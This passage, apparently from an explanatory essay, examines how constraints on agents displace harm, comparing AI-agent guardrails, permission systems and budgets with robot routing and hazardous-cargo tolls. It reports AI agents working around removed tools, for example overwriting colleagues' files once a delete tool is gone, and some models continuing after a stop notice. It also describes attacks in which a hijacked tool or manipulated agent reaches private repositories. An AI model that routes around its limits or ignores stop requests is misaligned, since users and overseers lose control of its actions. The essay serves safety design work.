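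In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) used paired runs to test five guardrails on 97 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. They compared only how many tasks the agent completed. With the AC4A guardrail, completion fell from 86% to 51% in one set-up, while with Progent it stayed at 88%. The comparison doesn't show what the agent did in the tasks it failed, or whether it caused more or less harm. If the user has to finish a task by hand, any harm from that also belongs in the total.

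Each task needs several runs with the constraint and several without it, because language models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. When Sharma and colleagues gave the guardrails identical inputs again, the guardrails made the same decision only 91 to 98% of the time. With one run in each condition, a tester could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the constraint.

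Detecting rare harms requires many more runs. If a constraint leads to a disastrous action in one task out of 1,000, a test of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of missing it. Paired runs also miss anything the agent learned under the constraint, unless the tester trains a second agent without the constraint, as with the Snake players.

### How weights can reverse the verdict

Adding up different harms requires a weight for each one. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) explains how to do this for crime. The evaluator estimates the change in each type of crime, multiplies it by that type's weight, and adds the results. Preventing 10 crimes with a weight of 10 counts as much as preventing 25 with a weight of 4.

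But the two results aren't equally certain, because the weight also multiplies the error. If both changes have a standard error of 5 crimes, the weighted errors are 50 and 20, even though both weighted totals are 100. Wheeler therefore advises leaving out any type of crime with fewer than five cases in any area or period, even murder, despite its very large weight. For an agent, a single disastrous action is still worth reporting separately, because it shows that such actions are possible, even if it is little evidence of how often they happen.

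Whether the policy in Bogotá was worthwhile could depend on how much weight each type of crime gets. Blattman and colleagues ruled out a fall of more than 2 to 3% in total crime, but they also found suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell by 5% across the city. A measure that gives enough weight to homicide and rape could therefore show a large benefit, even though a simple count of crimes gives little reason to continue the policy.

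For software agents, Sharma and colleagues sort unnecessary actions into four tiers by whether someone can undo the action and whom it affects.

| Unnecessary action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user (such as reading the wrong file) | 1 |
| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

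Suppose a company takes away an agent's tool for deleting files. In paired runs, this prevents 10 permanent deletions of the user's own files, but the agent makes room by overwriting shared files and permanently destroys 4 that belong to colleagues. With the weights above, the rule prevents 90 points of harm and adds 108, a displacement ratio of 1.2. If the weights only doubled from one tier to the next (1, 2, 4, 8), it would prevent 40 points and add 32, a ratio of 0.8. The rule increases total harm if destroying a colleague's file is more than 2.5 times as bad as destroying one of the user's own. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge the rule using their own weights.

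The same thing happened when Sharma and colleagues compared real guardrails. They presented each one with thousands of actions that the tasks didn't need and calculated the weighted share it would have allowed. This measures what a guardrail allows rather than the harm an agent does, but it depends on the weights in the same way. The table compares two of the guardrails, Permission Assistant and CaMeL, both using the model Claude Sonnet 5. A lower share is better.

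| Weights for the four tiers | Permission Assistant | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20.7% | 11.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Permission Assistant allows many unnecessary actions, but most are minor. It looks almost twice as bad as CaMeL when all actions count equally, and slightly better than CaMeL when each tier counts at least three times as much as the one below. The small lead under the standard weights could be due to chance.

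Most of the comparisons were less sensitive to the choice of weights. Sharma and colleagues ranked 11 combinations of guardrail and model, or 55 pairs. Their rank correlations imply that equal weights reversed the order of 9 pairs and weights that rise with each tier reversed at most 6.

All of these weightings use the same tiers, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with the tiers. The tiers don't reflect the size of the harm. An unauthorised transfer of one cent to a stranger gets the highest weight, while permanently deleting every file the user owns gets only a third as much. Changing the four weights can't fix this unless the tester also splits the tiers by the amount of money or data involved.

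## Designing constraints that allow for the agent's response

Measurements like these show what a constraint did to total harm once it was in force. A designer can often predict the result beforehand by working out what the agent will do under the new rule:

1. List what the agent wants and every option it has, including giving up.
2. Remove the options that the rule forbids.
3. Find the remaining option that serves the agent best.
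4. Add up all the harm that option causes, including the cost of any unfinished work.
5. If the total is too high, change the rule and go back to step 2.

For the delivery robot in the first office, route A takes 10 minutes and causes 3 units of harm, route B takes 12 minutes and causes 5, and route C takes 15 minutes and causes 1. Only route A uses the hallway.

| Rules | Robot's choice | Total harm |
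|---|---|---|
| None | A | 3 |
| Hallway closed | B | 5 |
| Route B forbidden | A | 3 |
| Hallway closed and route B forbidden | C | 1 |
| Charge of 1 minute per unit of harm | A | 3 |
| The same charge, with the hallway closed | C | 1 |
| Charge of 3 minutes per unit of harm | C | 1 |
| Hallway closed, and the robot may stop if every open route takes over 11 minutes | Stops | An undelivered parcel |

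Closing the hallway sends the robot to B, so the designer returns to step 2, forbids B as well, and gets C. Someone who tested the two bans separately would see no benefit from either and might reject both.

If the robot adds a penalty of $w$ minutes per unit of total harm, the routes take an effective $10 + 3w$, $12 + 5w$ and $15 + w$ minutes. With the hallway open, the robot takes C once $w$ exceeds 2.5. With the hallway closed, C only has to beat B, so the robot takes it once $w$ exceeds 0.75. Closing the hallway therefore raises total harm from 3 to 5 if $w$ is below 0.75, but lowers it from 3 to 1 if $w$ is between 0.75 and 2.5. The penalty must cover harm everywhere, not just in the hallway.

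The prediction is only as accurate as the list of options and the designer's idea of what the agent wants. In Verter and Kara's small road example, leaving one 17-minute route off the list put the truck on the wrong roads.

### Charges instead of closures

A government that can't assign routes to trucks with dangerous cargo may still be able to charge them tolls. *Toll Policies for Mitigating Hazardous Materials Transport Risk* (Marcotte, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) compares tolls with road closures and finds that tolls can achieve a lower total risk. The example below is simplified from the paper and uses invented risk figures.

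One truck can reach its destination through a town, through a village, or by a longer route that avoids both. A second truck must go through the town, and a third needs the road that leads to the town, so the regulator can't close either road.

| Route | Length | Risk | Cost with tolls of 2 (town) and 1 (village) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the town | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Through the village | 4 | 9 | 5 |
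| Avoiding both | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without regulation, two trucks drive through the town, for a total risk of 20. Only one of them has other routes. The regulator can keep that truck out of the town by closing the last stretch of its route, on the far side of the town. But the safe route, which avoids both the town and the village, uses the same stretch, so the truck goes through the village and the total falls only to 19. Tolls slightly higher than those in the table make the safe route the cheapest for this truck. The other truck pays the toll and still drives through the town, and the total falls to 10. A closure applies to every truck with the same cargo, whereas a toll turns away only those that would pay less to avoid the road than to use it.

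Marcotte and colleagues also proved that if the regulator can put a toll on every road, some set of tolls makes the lowest-risk routes the cheapest for carriers. The proof starts from the plan with the lowest total risk and caps the traffic on each road at its level in that plan. Carriers then minimise their own costs under these caps. The toll on each road is the amount they would save if its cap rose by one truck, so no toll is negative. In principle, a regulator without the legal power to assign a route to every shipment can therefore use tolls to achieve the same total risk.

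In Western Ontario, however, the best closures already came close to this minimum.

| Case | Exposure with tolls, compared with the best closures |
|---|---|
| The 53 largest shipments | −0.03% |
| All 287 shipments | −0.64% |
| All shipments, restricting only roads that expose at least 1,500 people | −1.0% |
| All shipments, restricting only roads that expose at least 10,000 people | No difference |
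| All shipments, when the regulator also counts carriers' costs | +0.2% |

Across all 287 shipments, carriers' costs, including tolls, were about 0.8% higher than under the closures. Tolls can also be unfair, because the regulator may charge a truck that endangers nobody to keep another truck off a dangerous road further on. Limiting tolls to roads that expose at least 1,500 people reduces this problem, and in Western Ontario it didn't raise exposure. Some roads can't have tolls for political or technical reasons, and bans are easier to introduce and change because they need no toll-collection facilities, as Su and Kwon (2018) point out in *Risk-Averse Network Design with Behavioral Conditional Value-at-Risk for Hazardous Materials Transportation*. In 2007, Marcotte and colleagues knew of no regulator that used tolls for this purpose.

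The case for tolls is therefore strongest where many agents share a road and only some have a safer alternative. A toll system is probably not worth the trouble where a few closures work almost as well.

### Limits on total harm and rules about effects

A designer can also limit total harm directly, as motion planners do when they limit the combined risk of a whole path. If the robot may cause no more than 2 units of harm on each delivery, C is the only permitted route. If it may cause no more than 20 units over ten deliveries, it will take A five times and C five times, which uses up the whole allowance. Displacement can't cause a net increase if the limit is no higher than the harm before the rule, but someone has to measure the harm on every route.

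Often nobody can measure an agent's total footprint, but people can name the result they want to prevent. In an earlier example, an agent that lost its tool for deleting files overwrote colleagues' files instead. A rule against permanently destroying other people's files would have covered both actions. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that refusals held better when they covered the forbidden effect and not just a single action, while agents' legitimate recovery from ordinary faults stayed almost the same.

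A rule that forbids an effect takes more work to write and enforce than one that forbids a tool, because the designer has to check every tool that could produce the effect. The rule can also be too broad: one against overwriting any shared file would stop an agent from updating a document at its owner's request. And because the rule doesn't restrict other effects, the designer has to consider what the agent will do when it can't produce the forbidden one.

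### A stop option the agent will accept

In the last row of the robot's table, closing the hallway makes the robot stop instead of taking B. If an undelivered parcel counts as less than 3 units of harm, this is better than leaving the hallway open. If someone then carries the parcel by hand, any harm from that trip belongs in the total too.

The manager has to choose the time limit carefully. If the limit were 13 minutes instead of 11, the robot would still take B when the hallway closed, and if it were 9, the robot would stop even with the hallway open and never deliver anything. An 11-minute limit also stops the robot from taking C, so the manager has to decide whether a safe but slow delivery would be better than none.

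Developers can write a similar preference into a language model's instructions. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). The company intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

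A written preference may not be enough, since some models in Munirathinam's tests continued after a notice to stop. Training matters too, because rewarding a model only for finished tasks gives it an incentive to avoid the stop option. Users can easily see the work left unfinished when an agent stops, and they may respond by giving it broader permissions so that it stops less often.

### Choosing permissions by testing substitutes

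A manager can list three routes through an office, but nobody can list everything that a language-model agent might do with 160 tools. The designer can instead remove a tool, run the task and watch what the agent does. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a system that uses such tests to choose an agent's permissions. It measures how much a task needs a tool by the difference

$$\Pr(\text{success with the tool}) - \Pr(\text{success without it}),$$

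with the other available tools unchanged and the test environment reset before each run.

In one case, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the terminal, which can run commands on a computer, made no detectable difference. The agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its normal runs, but when the terminal was removed, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. A designer who looked only at how often the agent used each tool would have kept the terminal, which is much more dangerous.

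Testing tools one at a time can mislead a designer when two tools can replace each other. Each looks unnecessary while the other is available, but the task fails if the designer removes both. Testing every combination is impossible with this many tools, so Luo and colleagues ran 512 trials on each of three sets of tasks and trained a model to predict success for untested combinations. Its predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% of the time when most were missing.

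The system also plans for an attacker who takes control of one tool and uses it to reach others. It picks permissions that keep the attacker's best option as limited as possible, which is another leader-follower problem. The table compares the results with those of an agent that had every tool.

| | All tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools available | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
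| High-risk tools an attacker could reach | 100% | 15.9% |
| Test attacks that led to a high-risk action | 58.2% | 6.1% |

The agent lost almost four-fifths of its tools with no statistically significant loss in task success. But the system checks only whether the agent can finish the task, not how much harm it does on the way. The hallway closure would pass a test that counted only finished deliveries, because the delivery robot still delivers every parcel by route B. The designer could fix this by also measuring total harm in the same test runs.

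Luo and colleagues add that their simulated environments are simpler than real ones and that the method assumes the agent's tasks stay much the same. The method also performed worst on the set of tasks where tools had the most complex substitutes, which is where a designer most needs good predictions.

### Visible costs and enforced budgets

An agent may take a harmful route because it doesn't know that a less harmful one exists. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose showing an agent how much of a budget each permission would use before it chooses. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time from this budget, which slowly refills. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and the amount rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together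 with a way to publish it. If the agent asks for more than the budget allows, the request goes to its owner.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a failing program. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and write it costs 12. An agent that reads first, asks for write access only when it knows the solution, and gives both permissions back afterwards spends 93 units. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240. These figures come from a short simulation that assumes the agent responds to the costs.

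Showing the costs may not change anything. The delivery robot would still take A if a screen displayed the harm on each route, because it minimises only time. An enforced budget works whether or not the agent pays attention to the costs. Let $e_t$ be the total power of the borrowed permissions at time $t$, $b$ the budget at the start, and $r$ the rate at which it refills. Unless the owner adds more,

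$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} e_t \, dt \le b + r(t_1 - t_0).$$

In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 units in an hour. Reading one code repository has a power of 1 and writing to it has a power of 3, so the agent can hold at most 15 read permissions or 5 write permissions for the whole hour. The actual number is lower because permissions use up the budget faster near a forbidden combination.

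The budget limits how much power the agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it does. An agent can publish a secret within seconds and use little of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend a hard ban, or approval for each use, when nobody can undo the misuse. They also acknowledge that the prices are arbitrary.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents under four conditions: no information about costs, an instruction to prefer weaker permissions, visible costs without a budget, and visible costs with an enforced budget. If visible costs work without a budget, designers could reduce risk with little effort. If only the budget makes a difference, the benefit comes from enforcement.

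### When the agent's response is uncertain

All these tools depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Even a designer who knows exactly what the agent wants may be unable to predict its choice between two equally good options. Let $x$ be the rule, $F(x,y)$ the total harm when the agent responds with $y$, and $S(x)$ the set of responses that are equally good for the agent. Caselli, Iori and Ljubić (2026), in *Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective*, describe two versions of the leader-follower model. The optimistic version assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, and the pessimistic version assumes the opposite:

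$$\text{optimistic: } \min_x \min_{y \in S(x)} F(x,y), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \min_x \max_{y \in S(x)} F(x,y).$$

In the toll example, tolls of exactly 2 and 1 make all three routes cost 5. Under the optimistic model, the truck takes the safe route, for a total risk of 10. Under the pessimistic model, it drives through the town, and the total stays at 20. Raising both tolls slightly breaks the tie, so both models give the same prediction.

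Small differences in cost may not determine a real driver's choice either. Su and Kwon give an example in which the government can close only one of three roads.

| Road | Cost to the carrier | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 50 |

If carriers always take the cheapest road, the best plan is to close road 2. They then switch to road 1, and the risk falls from 1.1 to 1.0. But road 3 costs only slightly more than road 1, so some carriers may choose it for reasons the government doesn't know about. If more than about 1 in 500 do, the average risk exceeds 1.1, and closing road 3 would have been better.

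Su and Kwon therefore predict the share of trucks on each open road $k$ by

$$\frac{e^{-\theta t_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta t_j}},$$

where $t_k$ is the cost of the road, the sum covers all open roads, and a larger $\theta$ means that carriers follow costs more strictly. With $\theta = 1$ and road 2 closed, about 27% of trucks take road 3, and the average risk is 14.2. With road 3 closed instead, the average stays at about 1.1.

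A plan with a low average risk can still allow a rare disaster. Su and Kwon therefore minimise conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In a case study, planning for uncertain routes and severe accidents in this way improved results by between 4.9% and 64.1% compared with a model that used the shortest routes and average risk, depending on how small a share of cases counted as the worst.

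Cautious constraints can burden agents that have no alternative. In the toll example, tolls of 4 and 3 would make the safe route cheaper than the others by 2, but the truck with no alternative would pay twice as much to drive through the town. The calculations are also slow. Su and Kwon's method took an average of three hours for a network with 105 junctions, and Caselli and colleagues note that leader-follower problems are hard to solve even when every relationship in them is linear.

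For software, repeated test runs can replace some of this theory. If an agent chooses a harmful substitute in 3 of 100 runs, the designer has a rough estimate of the share that Su and Kwon would have to model. That estimate may be wrong for unfamiliar tasks, so a pessimistic assumption makes sense where a single bad choice could be disastrous.

### When a local rule is right even if the total rises

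A rule that raises total harm may still be worth keeping if it prevents something irreversible, such as a death or the exposure of a secret to thousands of people. Giving permanent harm more weight in the total can account for this. In the office, closing the hallway lowers the weighted total if each unit of harm there is more than twice as bad as a unit elsewhere. But people may be certain that they want to rule out an outcome without being able to say how many smaller harms they would accept to prevent it, which is why Parkinson and colleagues keep absolute bans in their own proposal. In their simulated attack, the budget let a manipulated agent gain access to eight private code repositories, but the ban stopped it from publishing their contents.

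A similar argument applies to a uniquely valuable target. A museum may keep robots away from an irreplaceable painting even if the detour leads to more collisions with ordinary furniture. Washington's council partly relied on this argument when it banned dangerous cargo near the Capitol. The Oak Ridge researchers simply counted people near the tracks. That count could undervalue the ban, because a terrorist might be more likely to attack the Capitol than a small town on the detour.

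Fairness can also justify a higher total. If the same ten people suffer all the collisions in the hallway, they may have a reasonable claim to relief even if the alternative causes more collisions spread among hundreds of people. But fairness can also count against a local rule, as with Washington's ban, which would have moved danger to communities that had no vote on it. Spreading risk more evenly can also conflict with planning for the worst case, as Briere (2021) found for Nanchang, China, in *Pessimistic Hazmat Network Design Problem with Emergency Team Location*.

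Sometimes nobody has a reliable measure of the total. Su and Kwon describe the accident data for individual roads as rough estimates, usually based on national averages. If the true harm on the robot's route B could be anywhere from 1 to 9 units, closing the hallway could lower the total by 2 or raise it by 6. It is easy to check that a hallway is closed, whereas someone who calculates a total can choose assumptions that favour their own interests, as a railroad might when it compares its own routes. But the displaced harm may be large even if nobody has measured it, so it is better to start with a short trial and count incidents on route B than to assume that the closure is safe.

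These arguments can justify closing the hallway, but not leaving route B open when a safer route exists. Forbidding both routes protects the hallway just as well, but adds three minutes to each delivery.
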